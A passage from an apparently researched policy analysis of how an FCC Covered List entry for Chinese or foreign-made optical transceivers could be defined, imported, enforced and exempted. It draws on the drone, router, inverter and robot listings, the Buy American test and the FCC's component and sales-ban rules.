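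The exception is Extreme Networks' *GBIC, SFP (Mini-GBIC), QSFP+, XENPAK, and XFP Regulatory Compliance*, which claims Class A compliance for modules "when installed into Extreme products". This fits the view that the switch is the regulated device. None of these documents binds the FCC, and a cautious company may declare compliance even when it isn't required to. Still, a transceiver maker that has issued its own declarations for years would find it awkward to argue that its modules never needed them.

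A module sold by itself most likely needs an SDoC. A listing would make much of this question moot, because the 2022 order ended exemptions from authorization for covered equipment. Even a module that had never needed authorization would then need it and be unable to get it.

Section 2.1202 still leaves a gap in the import rules, because it excludes subassemblies, parts and components and makes no exception for covered equipment. The FCC has two good replies, since the exclusion does not apply to an "essentially completed device", which describes a sealed module ready to plug in, or to a device that is subject to the marketing rules by itself.

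### Three kinds of import

The ban is strongest when a distributor imports a new model for resale. Suppose the FCC has listed foreign-made transceivers and Innolight ships a new 1.6T model to an American distributor. Before the listing, the distributor would have been the responsible party and could have declared conformity itself. After the listing it cannot, so the shipment fails the main import condition. Importing the modules for resale also breaks the marketing rule.

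The result is less certain if the customer is a switch manufacturer. Under section 15.101, a peripheral or subassembly needs no authorization when sold to an equipment manufacturer for "further fabrication". That manufacturer must get the finished product authorized instead. The FCC would argue that covered equipment cannot use this exemption, and that plugging a finished module into a slot does not count as fabrication.

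A module that arrives inside a switch is harder to stop, because the switch has its own authorization and customs officers see only the switch. Section 2.903 bars authorization of equipment that contains a covered "modular transmitter", but that term means a radio module, such as one for Wi-Fi. The July 2026 rule on components would not help with a place-of-production listing either, since it applies only to parts from producers named on the List. The FCC could plausibly argue that a covered module remains covered when it is installed in other equipment, but section 2.903 does not clearly settle the question.

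Operators usually buy modules separately and plug them in on site, so this route is probably little used today. A ban that left it open would give them a reason to order switches with modules already in every slot. The officials drafting the determination could prevent this by stating that it covers modules installed in other equipment.

The third case is a cloud company that buys modules abroad and imports them for its own data centers. The marketing rule probably does not apply, because the company is not importing them for sale. But section 2.1204 covers all imports, and none of its conditions allows a company to import unauthorized devices for ordinary use. The personal-use condition allows an individual to import three devices. Section 2.805 would also prohibit the company from switching the modules on.

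The company's lawyers could also argue that the modules require no authorization if nobody markets them in the United States, but this would probably fail. The argument relies on section 2.1204, which allows imports of devices that do not require authorization, and section 15.101, which requires authorization before marketing. Accepting it would make the three-device limit pointless, and the 2022 order denies exemptions to covered equipment anyway. Section 302 also contains an own-use exception for electric utilities, which Congress would hardly have needed if every company already had one.

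Testing is the more practical loophole. An importer can bring in up to 4,000 unauthorized units of each distinct model or generation for testing and evaluation or product development. That is more than a fifth of the modules in an Nvidia GB200 cluster. The rules require the importer to disable or retrieve the modules after the evaluation, so it could not lawfully leave them running in a production network, but an outsider would struggle to tell a long evaluation from ordinary use.

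The rules also allow imports of unauthorized devices that only the US government will use. A data center built solely for federal agencies might therefore keep importing modules that a commercial data center could not, unless a separate purchasing rule prevented it.

### Checking modules at the border

Under section 2.1203, the importer, the final recipient or their customs broker decides whether a device meets an import condition. They must produce documents to support that decision if the FCC asks within a year of entry. The FCC does not routinely inspect shipments, but it may examine or test the device. If the device meets no import condition, customs officers can refuse entry or order the goods back to the port, and the importer may face civil or criminal penalties.

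Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officers can check a certified device by looking up its FCC ID. For an SDoC device, they have a label and a compliance statement that the importer may have written. The FCC logo is not much help, because it has been voluntary for SDoC devices since 2017 and the FCC says it gets many inquiries from CBP about equipment that carries the logo but appears to be unauthorized.

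*US weighs Chinese optical transceiver ban* (Li, 2026) and other sources describe a ban on new models. Such a ban would make this weakness worse, because an officer would need to know whether a model predated the listing. A certified device has a dated public grant, but the date for an SDoC device is in the company's own file, and a dishonest company could backdate the declaration.

Revised models would be a subtler problem. An SDoC covers only units "identical" to the sample the company tested, apart from normal variation in mass production. Under a strict reading, an 800G module with a cheaper laser would need a new declaration, which the listing would block. But the company decides whether the two versions are identical, and the FCC learns of the decision only if it asks. Manufacturers would face this decision often, because many revisions of current modules are still to come.

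Fines alone would not deter a large manufacturer. In 2024 the FCC proposed fining Eken, a foreign maker of doorbell cameras, about $730,000 for false statements about its American agent, the most the law allowed. Innolight's datacom business took in that much roughly every 36 minutes in the first quarter of 2026. The fine could be larger if the FCC counted many violations, but the American importer would face more pressure, because it is legally responsible for an SDoC product and could lose shipments. A handful of cloud companies buy a large share of the fastest modules. They have compliance departments and would be reluctant to sign a false declaration, so enforcement would be easier than it is for routers sold to millions of households.

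### What the July 2026 proposals would change

At a meeting in July 2026, the FCC proposed to close several of these gaps. The proposals, published in the Federal Register in August, are separate from the rules it adopted at the same meeting.

| Subject | Existing rule | Proposal | Likely effect on a transceiver ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDoC records | No filing with the FCC | Companies register each device and get a public identification number | Officers could look up a module |
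| Devices in listed categories | SDoC remains open to producers the List does not name | Every device in the category needs certification | An outside body would review claims that a module is not covered |
| Test imports of covered equipment | 4,000 units of each model | 40 units of each model | Test imports could no longer equip a cluster |
| Other imports of covered equipment | Same conditions as other devices | Only with a valid authorization, for export, or for government use or related product development | The own-use argument would lose its footing |

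Registration would reverse a 1996 decision, in which the FCC concluded that filing would add nothing as long as competent laboratories did the testing properly. The FCC no longer assumes that they do, and over the past year it has removed 28 entities from the authorization system for improper conduct or on national security grounds. It has not decided whether registration should apply to all SDoC devices or only to those in listed categories.

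For a ban on new models, registration would be the most useful of these changes, provided companies had to register their existing models before a listing. The FCC would then have a fixed record of what was already on the market. If registration began after the listing, a manufacturer could register a new design as an existing model.

Mandatory certification would go further, but it would also burden the suppliers meant to replace the Chinese ones. It would apply regardless of who made the device, so Coherent would have to certify its modules too, just as its customers needed more of them. The FCC asked whether the number of products affected each year would be nearer 10,000 or 100,000, which suggests it did not know how large the burden would be. The proposal covers drones, their critical components and routers, and the FCC asked whether to extend it to categories listed later. It also asked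 whether manufacturers with a Conditional Approval (an exemption for a specific product) could keep using SDoC.

The import proposals would do the most to resolve the case of the cloud company buying equipment for its own use. Importers could no longer bring in covered equipment on the ground that it needs no authorization, because the new list of import conditions omits that one. The head of the FCC's engineering office could still approve test imports of more than 40 units. A manufacturer could also still argue that its product falls under the separate exclusion for subassemblies in section 2.1202, because the FCC does not discuss that exclusion in its explanation.

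### Where evasion would show

The form of the listing would determine which kinds of evasion were worth trying. If the List named Innolight, the obvious evasion would be selling under another brand. The 2022 order extends producer-based listings to subsidiaries and affiliates, so selling through TeraHop would not be a lawful way around the ban, but an inspector would have to know that TeraHop and Innolight were connected. The FCC has asked whether companies should disclose all the brand names they use, and how it could get the same disclosure for SDoC devices, which do not appear in its authorization database.

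If the List covered all foreign-made modules, a manufacturer could not evade the listing by changing the brand or shipping through Thailand. It would have to claim that it made the module in the United States or that the model predated the listing. Signs of a false claim might include an American plant shipping more modules than its assembly lines could produce, or a supposedly older model that first sold after the listing. Investigators could also look for repeated test shipments to the same data center, or a sudden rise in imports of switches with modules already installed.

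The modules themselves offer some evidence, because each stores its maker's name, part number, serial number and a date code in a small memory that the switch can read. An operator could check thousands of installed modules without unplugging any. But the date code shows when a module was made, not when it was designed, and sellers of compatible modules routinely program the identity fields with values that a particular brand of switch accepts. Factory records and invoices would be harder to fake consistently. The FCC would need to move quickly, because an importer must produce its compliance documents only if they are requested within a year of entry.

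## Writing the definition and the exemptions: drones, routers, inverters and robots

Officials drafting a transceiver entry can model it on four recent place-of-production listings, which cover drones, consumer routers, power inverters and mobile robots. None was clear as first written. The FCC changed the drone and inverter entries within a month and had to issue further guidance on routers and robots almost as quickly.

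### The four listings

| Product and listing date | What the entry covers | Main risks that officials cited | Early corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones and critical components, December 22, 2025 | All uncrewed aircraft, plus an open-ended list of parts | Spying, data theft, attacks on large events, reliance on foreign supply | Two broad exemptions, January 7, 2026 |
| Routers, March 23, 2026 | Consumer-grade devices, mainly for home use | Hacking of homes and infrastructure, reliance on foreign supply | Guidance on business routers, March 31 |
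| Power inverters, July 28, 2026 | Connected power converters; since August, only those that work with the grid | Remote shutdown, data theft, reliance on foreign supply | New definition, August 20 |
| Advanced robotic devices, July 28, 2026 | Networked ground robots over 4.4 pounds | Surveillance, remote hijacking, reliance on foreign supply | Guidance on warehouse vehicles, August 20 |

The drone entry was the broadest and needed the most correction. The FCC listed "critical components" as well as aircraft, and its definition of them "includes but is not limited to" named parts such as flight controllers, cameras, batteries and motors. The FCC did not define "produced in a foreign country", so an American company that put a foreign motor in its drone could not be sure whether the drone counted as foreign-produced.

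Sixteen days later, the FCC (2026) announced that the Department of War had cleared two groups of products until January 1, 2027: everything on the Blue UAS list, which is the department's list of vetted drones and parts, and anything that counts as a "domestic end product" under federal purchasing rules. Morrison Foerster attributes the change to the original ban being overbroad. The FCC later removed toy drones from the ban, and in July the FCC (2026) reported that the department had extended both January exemptions to the start of 2028.

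The router entry defines routers by their intended use. The FCC (2026) adopted a definition from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which covers devices "primarily intended for residential use" that a customer can install. Officials had better evidence for routers than for drones, because hackers had used foreign-made routers in the Volt, Flax and Salt Typhoon attacks on American infrastructure. They also defined production very broadly, as any major stage of making the device, including design and development. Under a literal reading, a router that a Texas factory builds to a Taiwanese design is foreign-produced.

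The FCC clarified the scope of the router entry a week after the listing, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *FCC Revises Guidance on Consumer-Grade Routers Added to Covered List* (2026). The entry excludes routers meant exclusively for industrial, enterprise or military use. It includes home routers that a technician installs, which is somewhat at odds with the idea of a device that customers can install themselves.

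The first inverter definition was both too narrow and too broad. It described a "bidirectional" device that converts direct current to alternating current or the reverse. Many ordinary solar inverters convert power only one way, so a literal reading could have excluded them. The definition also covered equipment that never connects to the public grid. The law firm Cooley (2026) says the definition confused the industry.

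The Department of War sent a second determination on August 19, and the FCC (2026) published a new definition the next day. The entry now covers only inverters meant to work in parallel with an electric utility, as the safety standard UL 1741 defines them. The department reasoned that a fault in an off-grid inverter stays local. But the correction also widened the entry to cover an inverter that can accept a communications component, even if the manufacturer ships it without one, and it states that wired connections count. The department also excluded inverters that qualify for a domestic manufacturing tax credit.

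The robot definition is the most technical. A robot must move on the ground, operate at a distance from its human supervisor, weigh more than 4.4 pounds with its dock, and contain a sensor, control software and a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second. That speed is also the FCC's threshold for advanced communications service, so the drafters may have chosen it to tie robots to the statute. The entry excludes cars, trains, medical devices and fixed factory arms, but it covers robot vacuums and lawn mowers, as K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) points out. Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) says warehouse vehicles may also count, even if they follow fixed paths.

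K&L Gates also notes that officials cited specific, dated security incidents involving robots already in use. They have no comparable public case for transceivers.

A transceiver definition could fail in similar ways. A definition limited to pluggable modules with a DSP would miss linear pluggable optics, which rely on the switch instead of a DSP to process the signal. Officials would also have to decide whether to include active optical cables, which have a transceiver fixed to each end, and co-packaged optics, in which the manufacturer builds the optical parts next to the switch chip. A definition wide enough for all of these, such as any device that turns electrical signals into light and back, would also cover the fiber terminals that phone companies install in homes. As the inverter correction did with UL 1741, officials could borrow an industry standard, using the specifications for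 common module formats such as OSFP and QSFP-DD and adding the other designs by name.

### What "foreign-produced" means

For inverters and robots, officials took their definition from government purchasing law. A product is foreign-produced unless it is a domestic end product under 48 CFR 25.101(a), a regulation that implements the Buy American statute. The test has two parts:

1. The manufacturer must make the product in the United States.
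2. Domestic components must account for more than 65% of the cost of all components. This threshold applies to items delivered from 2024 through 2028, and rises to 75% in 2029.

The company's nationality is irrelevant. The second part also excludes the cost of final assembly, so the precise alignment and testing of a transceiver would add nothing to its domestic share. A component's origin depends on where it is made. Broadcom and Marvell are American, but contract chipmakers in Taiwan make most of their advanced chips, so a DSP from either company could count as foreign. Components of unknown origin generally count as foreign too, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026), so a manufacturer would need records from its suppliers.

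Lawyers are less sure how much work a company must do in the United States to satisfy the first part. Wiley's alert on the drone exemptions, *FCC Issues Exemptions, Clarifications for Sweeping Prohibition of Foreign-Made Drones*, uses a customs concept, the product's last "substantial transformation". Morgan Lewis warns that the Buy American analysis does not necessarily match the customs one. A company that imported finished optical assemblies and only closed the housing in Texas would be taking a risk under either test.

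Off-the-shelf goods create a larger uncertainty because federal purchasing rules waive the 65% requirement for them. These are, roughly, goods that a company sells in quantity on the open market and offers to the government unchanged, and many transceivers would qualify. The first part of the test still applies, so a module from a Chinese factory would fail, but one assembled in the United States entirely from Chinese parts could pass.

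The robot entry refers to the purchasing regulation without restating it, which arguably brings in the regulation's waiver for off-the-shelf goods. Morgan Lewis and Morrison Foerster mention this waiver, while Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* describes both parts of the test as necessary. The FCC wrote out both parts in the August inverter definition and did not mention the waiver. The most natural reading is that an inverter now needs 65% domestic content even if it is sold off the shelf.

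An example shows how much depends on this. The figures are invented, and each module contains $500 of components.

| | Module A | Module B | Module C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of final assembly | Thailand | United States | United States |
| Origin of DSP ($200) | United States | China | United States |
| Origin of lasers and optical chips ($150) | United States | China | United States |
| Origin of circuit board and microcontroller ($100) | China | China | China |
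| Origin of housing and connectors ($50) | China | United States | China |
| Domestic share of component cost | 70% | 10% | 70% |
| Result under both parts, through 2028 | Foreign | Foreign | Domestic |
| Result under both parts, from 2029 | Foreign | Foreign | Foreign |
| Result if the off-the-shelf waiver applies | Foreign | Domestic | Domestic |

Modules A and C contain the same parts and differ only in where they are assembled. Module C's manufacturer could keep its status in 2029 by buying the housing and connectors in the United States, which would raise the domestic share to 80%. Module B passes only with the waiver. Officials who want to keep Chinese components out should copy the August inverter wording.

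Even that wording tests cost and does not address security. Module C passes with a Chinese microcontroller, and the firmware on it could also be Chinese, because the test does not cover who wrote it. The broader router wording would help here, because it would treat module C as foreign-produced if a Chinese company had designed it, wherever the parts came from.

### Worldwide, China-only or data-center-only

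All four listings apply to production anywhere outside the United States. The transceiver draft is reportedly aimed at Chinese devices, and section 2 of the Secure Networks Act does not require a listing to cover all foreign production, so officials could choose either scope. The table shows how each option would affect new models, before any Conditional Approvals.

| New module | Worldwide entry | Entry for modules made in China | Entry for modules from Chinese-owned companies | Worldwide entry for data-center use only |
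|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innolight, made in China for a data center | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Innolight, made in Southeast Asia for a data center | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| American company, made in China for a data center | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| American company, made in Southeast Asia for a data center | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
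| Innolight, made in China for a phone network | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |

Arnold & Porter's *The FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026) predicts a worldwide entry with Conditional Approvals, because the FCC has followed that pattern so far. A worldwide entry would cover Innolight's factories in Southeast Asia without any inquiry into who owns them. It would also give officials leverage, since every foreign producer would need a plan to manufacture in the United States to get an approval.

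However, a worldwide entry would block new models from nearly every supplier until the exemptions arrived, because hardly anyone makes transceivers in volume in the United States. Arnold & Porter notes that American-owned companies producing abroad get no special treatment. The security case is also weaker for allied countries. The Disruptive Competition Project, a blog run by the trade group CCIA, makes this argument about close allies and estimates that the FCC's place-of-production restrictions could cost about $4.4 billion over five years.

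The administration's answer is that it objects to dependence on any foreign country. The router determination quotes the president's security strategy, under which the United States must "never be dependent on any outside power for core components". Avoiding such dependence is a coherent industrial policy, but it does little to explain a measure that officials have reportedly justified by the danger of Chinese theft and sabotage.

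A China-only entry would fit that danger much better. Coherent and Lumentum could launch new models from the first day, at least those made outside China. Some lawmakers prefer this approach for robots. Cleary's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) reports that a House defense bill targets humanoid robots from foreign adversaries.

"Chinese" is hard to define. If the entry covered only modules made in China, Innolight could move production to Southeast Asia and ship the same design with the same firmware. A test based on ownership would stop that, but officials would have to trace shareholders and affiliates. It would also leave out modules made in American companies' factories in China, even though Beijing could still block their export.

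An entry limited to data centers would resemble the router listing, which depends on where people use the product. It would not affect phone companies, universities or hospitals. But the same 800G module can go into a cloud company's switch or a phone company's, so an importer could declare one use and sell for the other. The limit would also weaken the argument that transceivers count as communications equipment. Covering only modules of 400G and above would achieve much the same result with fewer problems. It would exempt most older telecom equipment, and an inspector could usually check a module's speed from its part number.

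The most workable option is probably a worldwide entry that exempts trusted suppliers from the day it takes effect. The drafters would still have to decide who counts as Chinese, but the government would not have to show that a module is Chinese, as it would under a China-only entry. Instead, the supplier, which has the ownership and factory records, would have to show that it is not.

Officials can exempt a whole class of products at once, as the Department of War did for drones in January and inverters in August. Both exemptions came only after the listing. If officials did the same with transceivers, the companies that are supposed to replace Innolight could not launch new models between the listing and the exemption.

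### Applying for a Conditional Approval

A foreign producer with a Conditional Approval can keep getting FCC authorization for new models. Either the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security can grant Conditional Approvals for drones, routers and inverters, but only the Department of War can grant them for robots. The applicant emails its file to an FCC address, and the FCC updates the Covered List if a department approves.

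The FCC asks for three kinds of information in the router guidance it published with the listing. Morgan Lewis describes nearly identical requirements for inverters and robots.

- Ownership: all parents, subsidiaries, affiliates and joint ventures, anyone holding at least 5% of the equity, the nationality of directors and executives, and any ownership, funding or influence by a foreign government.
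- Supply chain: a full list of parts with the country of origin of each, the origin of the design and firmware, who is responsible for software updates, how far supply depends on each country, and what happens if a sole supplier fails. The company must also explain why it does not already make the product in the United States.
- American production: a plan with dates for starting or expanding manufacturing in the United States, the investment planned over the next one to five years, and a named person or office that will report progress every quarter.

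For transceivers, the questions about firmware and updates address the security problem much more directly than the Buy American test does. To answer them, companies such as Coherent would have to tell the government exactly which parts they buy from China.

A corporate officer must certify the application. If a company knowingly misrepresents something important, it loses any approval and cannot apply again. The departments have set no deadline for a decision, and the guidance includes no appeal process. Applications for drones, inverters and robots are due by January 1, 2028.

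The guidance does not exclude Chinese companies, so Innolight could apply with a plan for an American factory. Its chances would look poor, given the questions about foreign ownership and influence. The FCC's March guidance on routers also lets a company apply if it only designs the product, and one approval can cover several models. An American switch manufacturer could therefore seek approval for all the modules it designs and has a contractor build in Thailand.

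Router approvals last up to 18 months. Drone approvals were due to end on December 31, 2026, but the Department of War dropped that date in July. They now continue as long as the company keeps to its plan for American production, subject to updated vetting.

### Approvals so far

According to the FCC, 15 companies held approvals for drones or drone components and 14 held approvals for routers by July 21, 2026. The router companies include the American brands Netgear and eero (which Amazon owns), Finland's Nokia, France's Sagemcom, and Taiwanese manufacturers such as Arcadyan and Sercomm. Some approvals are broad. Netgear's covers its whole Nighthawk and Orbi ranges, and Arcadyan's covers equipment it makes for T-Mobile, AT&T and Verizon.

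The first router approvals, for Netgear and the network equipment maker Adtran, came 22 days after the listing, compared with 85 days for the first drone approvals. The router approvals are the more encouraging precedent for transceivers, because the departments quickly approved large manufacturers that produce in Asia for American customers.

The FCC's July list of approvals does not include DJI, which has sued over its listing, or TP-Link, a router brand with Chinese origins. Because the list has only approvals, it does not show whether either company applied, who else is waiting, or whom the departments have turned down. It also predates the inverter and robot listings.

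### Could supply keep up?

Existing transceiver models would stay on sale, with no limit on how many a company could import, so Innolight could build more of a 1.6T module that it already sells. This weakens industry's main objection in the first months, which is that nobody can replace Chinese transceivers quickly. The FCC has also let manufacturers in each of the four categories update the software of older models. For inverters and robots, that permission runs until at least January 1, 2029.

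Hardware changes are harder. Cooley explains that manufacturers can petition for a waiver, provided the change does not improve the device, create a distinct model to market, or replace an American component with a foreign one. The FCC has granted such waivers for routers. A similar waiver would let a transceiver maker replace a discontinued chip, but many planned revisions are meant to improve performance or use cheaper parts. Because the FCC designed these waivers for certified devices, it would also have to adapt them for transceivers that rely on an SDoC.

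Conditional Approvals would let non-Chinese suppliers launch new models, and *US curbs on Chinese data-center optics open orders to non-China suppliers* (Liu, 2026) reported that orders could move to those suppliers. But approval alone would not add assembly lines or workers trained to align the optics. The market would still lose new models from its largest producers, which are Chinese, unless the departments approved them too, and the departments have given little sign of doing so.

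If the FCC published a listing around the end of 2026, cloud companies could probably rely on existing models until 3.2T modules arrive, perhaps in 2028. That would give other suppliers a little over a year to expand, and Counterpoint doubts that is enough. The objection is therefore much more convincing for 2028 than for 2027.

The executives' estimate of up to a decade matters more for the terms of the approvals, because every applicant must promise American production. Under the router model, a transceiver company would have to seek an extension within 18 months and show its progress. The drone model would suit the industry better, because a company could keep its approval for years as long as it met the dates in its own plan.

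## Named companies, components and models already approved

A place-of-production listing would stop new models of foreign-made transceivers but leave existing models on sale, and it would not clearly cover a Chinese module inside another company's switch. Since October 2025, the FCC has adopted two rules that could help close these gaps. One covers components but applies only to companies named on the List. The other lets the agency stop sales of already approved models.

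### Listing transceiver makers by name

Officials could list Innolight, Eoptolink and other Chinese makers by name instead of listing all foreign-made modules. Each name would have to come from a national security determination. When a commenter asked the FCC to add the chipmakers that Congress had restricted in federal purchasing, the agency replied in its *Third Report and Order and Third Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) that it could not add them itself.

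A named listing extends to affiliates, so listing Innolight would cover its factories in Southeast Asia and its TeraHop brand. The FCC also reads "produced by" broadly. Under its 2025 guidance, a company probably produces a device if it controls any major stage of making it, such as design, manufacturing or assembly, and a device can have several producers. A module that Innolight assembled for an American brand would therefore count as Innolight's. But if an American manufacturer licensed an Innolight design and built the module in Texas, the module might not count as Innolight's, because the FCC has said it did not intend a design's origin to be decisive by itself.

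| | Listing that names Innolight | Listing of all foreign-made transceivers |
|---|---|---|
| New Innolight modules made in Southeast Asia | Blocked | Blocked |
| New Innolight modules made in the United States | Blocked | Allowed if they pass the domestic-content test |
| New modules made in China by a company not named | Allowed | Blocked |
| New Coherent modules made in Southeast Asia | Allowed | Blocked without an exemption |
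| Innolight's other communications equipment | Blocked if the entry is broad enough | Allowed |
| Other companies' products with Innolight parts | Blocked in some cases | Not affected by the component rule |

An entry's wording determines which products it covers. Huawei's covers all its telecommunications and video surveillance equipment, but an entry for Innolight could be limited to transceivers. An entry limited to certain uses can still block equipment meant for other uses. The Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera entries are limited by use, yet the FCC will not authorize any new telecommunications or video equipment from those companies until it approves a plan to keep the equipment out of the listed uses. As of June 2026, the FCC had not approved one.

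The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a think tank that favors tighter restrictions, told the FCC that a List built mainly around specific firms could not fully address the risks from foreign adversaries. That argument is weaker for transceivers than for products with many small makers. By TrendForce's figures, naming three companies (Innolight, Eoptolink and Cambridge Industries Group) would cover more than four-fifths of Chinese manufacturing capacity, and Coherent and Lumentum would not need exemptions. But smaller Chinese makers could expand to fill the gap, and officials would need a new determination for each one.

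Officials could also do both, as they did with drones in December 2025. A similar pair of entries for transceivers would trigger the component rule.

### When a component bars the whole device

A listed company could not get its own new devices approved, but until this year other companies could still build its parts into theirs, as Lerman Senter's *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules* (2026) explains. The FCC had closed this gap only for radio modules. On July 22, 2026, it extended the ban to "logic-bearing hardware components". The rule took effect on October 13, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

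A logic-bearing hardware component is any physical part, from a single chip to a whole module, that uses digital techniques and timing signals faster than 9,000 pulses a second. Parts that use radio frequency energy to process data also count. The FCC borrowed most of this wording from its definition of a digital device. A transceiver counts as a component, and so do the DSP and microcontroller inside it. Housings, cables, resistors and plain battery cells do not count. A bare laser probably does not either, because it contains no digital logic.

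The FCC clearly had transceivers in mind, since it cited comments that listed them among the components at issue. In one of those comments, David Feith and Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, argued that the risks were especially high in data centers. Reuters reported the draft ban less than two weeks after the FCC adopted the rule.

A device that contains a listed company's component cannot get authorization if the List would bar the same device had that company made all of it. Otherwise, the component alone does not bar the device. The table applies this test to new products from an American brand.

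| New American-branded product | Entry covers only the listed firm's transceivers | Entry covers all the listed firm's telecommunications equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Switch sold with the listed firm's module inside | Not barred | Barred |
| Switch with the listed firm's signal-processing chip | Not barred | Barred |
| Transceiver with the listed firm's signal-processing chip | Barred | Barred |
| Switch with a module or chip from an unlisted Chinese firm | Not barred | Not barred |

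As the first row shows, if the entry covered only Innolight's transceivers, Innolight could still get a switch of its own approved, so an American switch with an Innolight module inside would pass the test. To block that switch, the FCC would have to rely on the uncertain argument that an installed module remains covered. Officials who want to stop preinstalled modules should use the broader wording, as Congress did for Huawei. A new American switch that contains a Huawei chip or module can no longer get authorization.

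The rows on chips matter less for now, because Innolight and Eoptolink use American companies' DSPs. They would matter if Chinese chipmakers won that business and officials listed them. In every case, a switch that ships with empty slots is unaffected, so the listing has to stop the operator's separate purchase of modules.

The rule does not apply to place-of-production listings because the test requires a named company, and those listings do not name one. Without this limit, an American company that made one kind of router in Taiwan might have its chips barred from other companies' routers. The FCC also declined to bar components from every company under a foreign adversary's control. It said that little evidence supported such a ban and that commenters had shown enormous practical difficulties, but it left the question open.

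CTIA wanted the rule limited to components that can route traffic or expose user data. The FCC replied that a compromised chip can disrupt a device without doing either, which fairly describes the sabotage risk in a transceiver. The FCC's case on costs and benefits is weaker. It expects device makers to spend less than $300 million at first and up to $40 million a year after that, and it estimates that the benefits could exceed $1 billion a year. But the benefit estimate assumes that the rule would prevent a certain share of cyberattacks and disruptions, and the FCC offers no evidence for that share.

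Products approved before October 13 are unaffected. The FCC also exempted applications that were pending on that date, unless the applicant later changes a logic-bearing component. This second exemption gives little help to makers of switches and transceivers that use a Supplier's Declaration of Conformity (SDoC), because they do not file applications.

### Open proposals on parts lists, software and rebranding

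The FCC proposed further measures in July but has not adopted them. It set a September 21 deadline for the last round of comments (FCC, 2026).

One proposal would require companies applying for certification to submit a signed bill of materials for hardware and software. The document would list who made each component, where, and what share of the component value came from each country. Companies would have to report changes within 30 days. The FCC estimates the cost at up to $10,000 for each hardware product and under $5,000 for each existing software program, and thinks about half of the equipment seeking authorization already meets the requirements. It also asked about a narrower option, which would limit the lists to a few critical components, such as optical transceivers.

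The agency can cite a recent case to support this. In July it ordered Odyssey Robot, a drone company, to explain why it should keep its authorizations after it allegedly claimed that its foreign-made drones were American. The FCC found out only because the company had volunteered the name of an American assembler, which denied building the drones. Bills of materials would give investigators more to check. But for most transceivers, they would help only if the FCC also required certification or added those devices to its proposed register of SDoC devices.

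Software is a larger gap, because the component rule covers only hardware. An American-built module could run firmware written by a listed company. The FCC has asked whether to bar devices that contain such software, or to presume against them unless the applicant shows they are safe. It estimates the annual cost at under $50 million. The FCC already has one precedent, since the List covers equipment with built-in Kaspersky security software. This may be the most useful of the open proposals for transceivers, because an attacker would most plausibly hide a shutdown timer in the microcontroller's firmware.

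The FCC is also trying to stop white labeling, in which one company sells another's product under its own brand. Its main example is Eken, the doorbell camera maker it proposed to fine in 2024. Twelve days after an FCC commissioner publicly began asking retailers about security flaws in Eken's cameras, a company called Converge Beauty obtained new FCC IDs for electrically identical cameras. Eken employees had signed the filing, and Converge Beauty did not have to submit new test reports.

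The agency may require applicants to name every company that produced a device and to disclose identical products sold under other names. It also asked whether to write its broad reading of "produced by" into the rules. Eagle Electronics, an American module maker, wants an exception for foreign designs when an American company controls the final design and firmware and gets an independent security review. Its competitor Telit Cinterion instead wants the definition of a producer to include anyone who signs a device's firmware or controls its updates. Eagle's exception would let an American manufacturer license a listed company's transceiver design, which could help replace Chinese supply more quickly.

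### Stopping sales of older models

When the FCC stopped authorizing covered equipment in 2022, it left earlier approvals in place. The FCC's *Second Report and Order and Second Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025), adopted on October 28, 2025, lets the agency forbid further imports and sales of previously approved covered products without revoking their authorizations, so owners can keep using what they have. The order took effect on December 26 (Federal Register, 2025).

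The Bureau and the FCC's engineering office make the decision together, without a vote by the commissioners. They must first publish a notice describing the equipment and take comments for at least 30 days. They then decide whether a ban serves the public interest, giving "particular weight" to the national security determination behind the listing. They can also consider supply chains, unsold stock and goods in transit. The notice can describe a whole List entry, so the FCC would not have to identify every SDoC model before restricting transceivers.

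According to Akin Gump's *FCC Seeks Comment on Limiting Continued Importation and Marketing*, the FCC first used this power in a notice of June 26, 2026. The FCC's *Prohibit the Importation and Marketing of Previously Authorized Covered Communications Equipment* (2026) applies to equipment that was added to the List in 2024 or earlier and had been authorized before the 2022 rules. This is mainly Huawei and ZTE equipment, equipment from Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera for the listed uses, and devices with built-in Kaspersky software. The ban took effect on July 16. The Bureau suspended the part on surveillance of critical infrastructure until the FCC redefined that term, which it did in the July order.

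Trade groups for cable and telephone companies asked for a longer transition to deal with stock, shipments and contracts. The Bureau refused, partly because they had provided no specific data and partly because it feared that importers would use the extra time to flood the market. It also rejected Hytera's request to exempt spare parts because it thought exempting them would defeat the purpose of the ban. Small dealers described their losses. One security installer had $28,000 of Hikvision stock and said the brand accounted for all its revenue. The Bureau accepted that some companies would lose money but gave priority to national security.

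Hikvision objected that the FCC had no statutory authority to stop sales of equipment it had already approved, and that the notice did not specify which authorizations it affected. The Bureau replied that the agency had already explained its authority and that the List showed which equipment was covered and when it was added. The Bureau accepted one argument from Hikvision and Hytera, that the ban should not reach uses outside their List entries. Hikvision's challenge to the underlying 2025 order was still pending in the federal appeals court in Washington when the Bureau issued its notice.

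This precedent gives the FCC a procedure for older transceivers, but much of the Bureau's reasoning would not apply to them. The Bureau relied on the small number of manufacturers, the availability of alternatives and the years since the equipment had last been eligible for approval. Soon after a listing, only the first of these might be true of transceivers. Cloud companies could also provide the data that the trade groups lacked. They would have time to stockpile transceivers, since the 2026 ban took effect 111 days after the FCC first proposed it.

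The FCC has since shown interest in using the power against equipment listed by place of production. *Seek Comment on Prohibiting the Importation and Marketing of Certain Covered UAS* (2026) proposed on July 17 to stop imports and sales of some foreign-made drones that the agency had already approved and had listed less than seven months earlier. Transceiver buyers therefore can't assume that an older model will stay on sale for years.

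### How a listing can block updates

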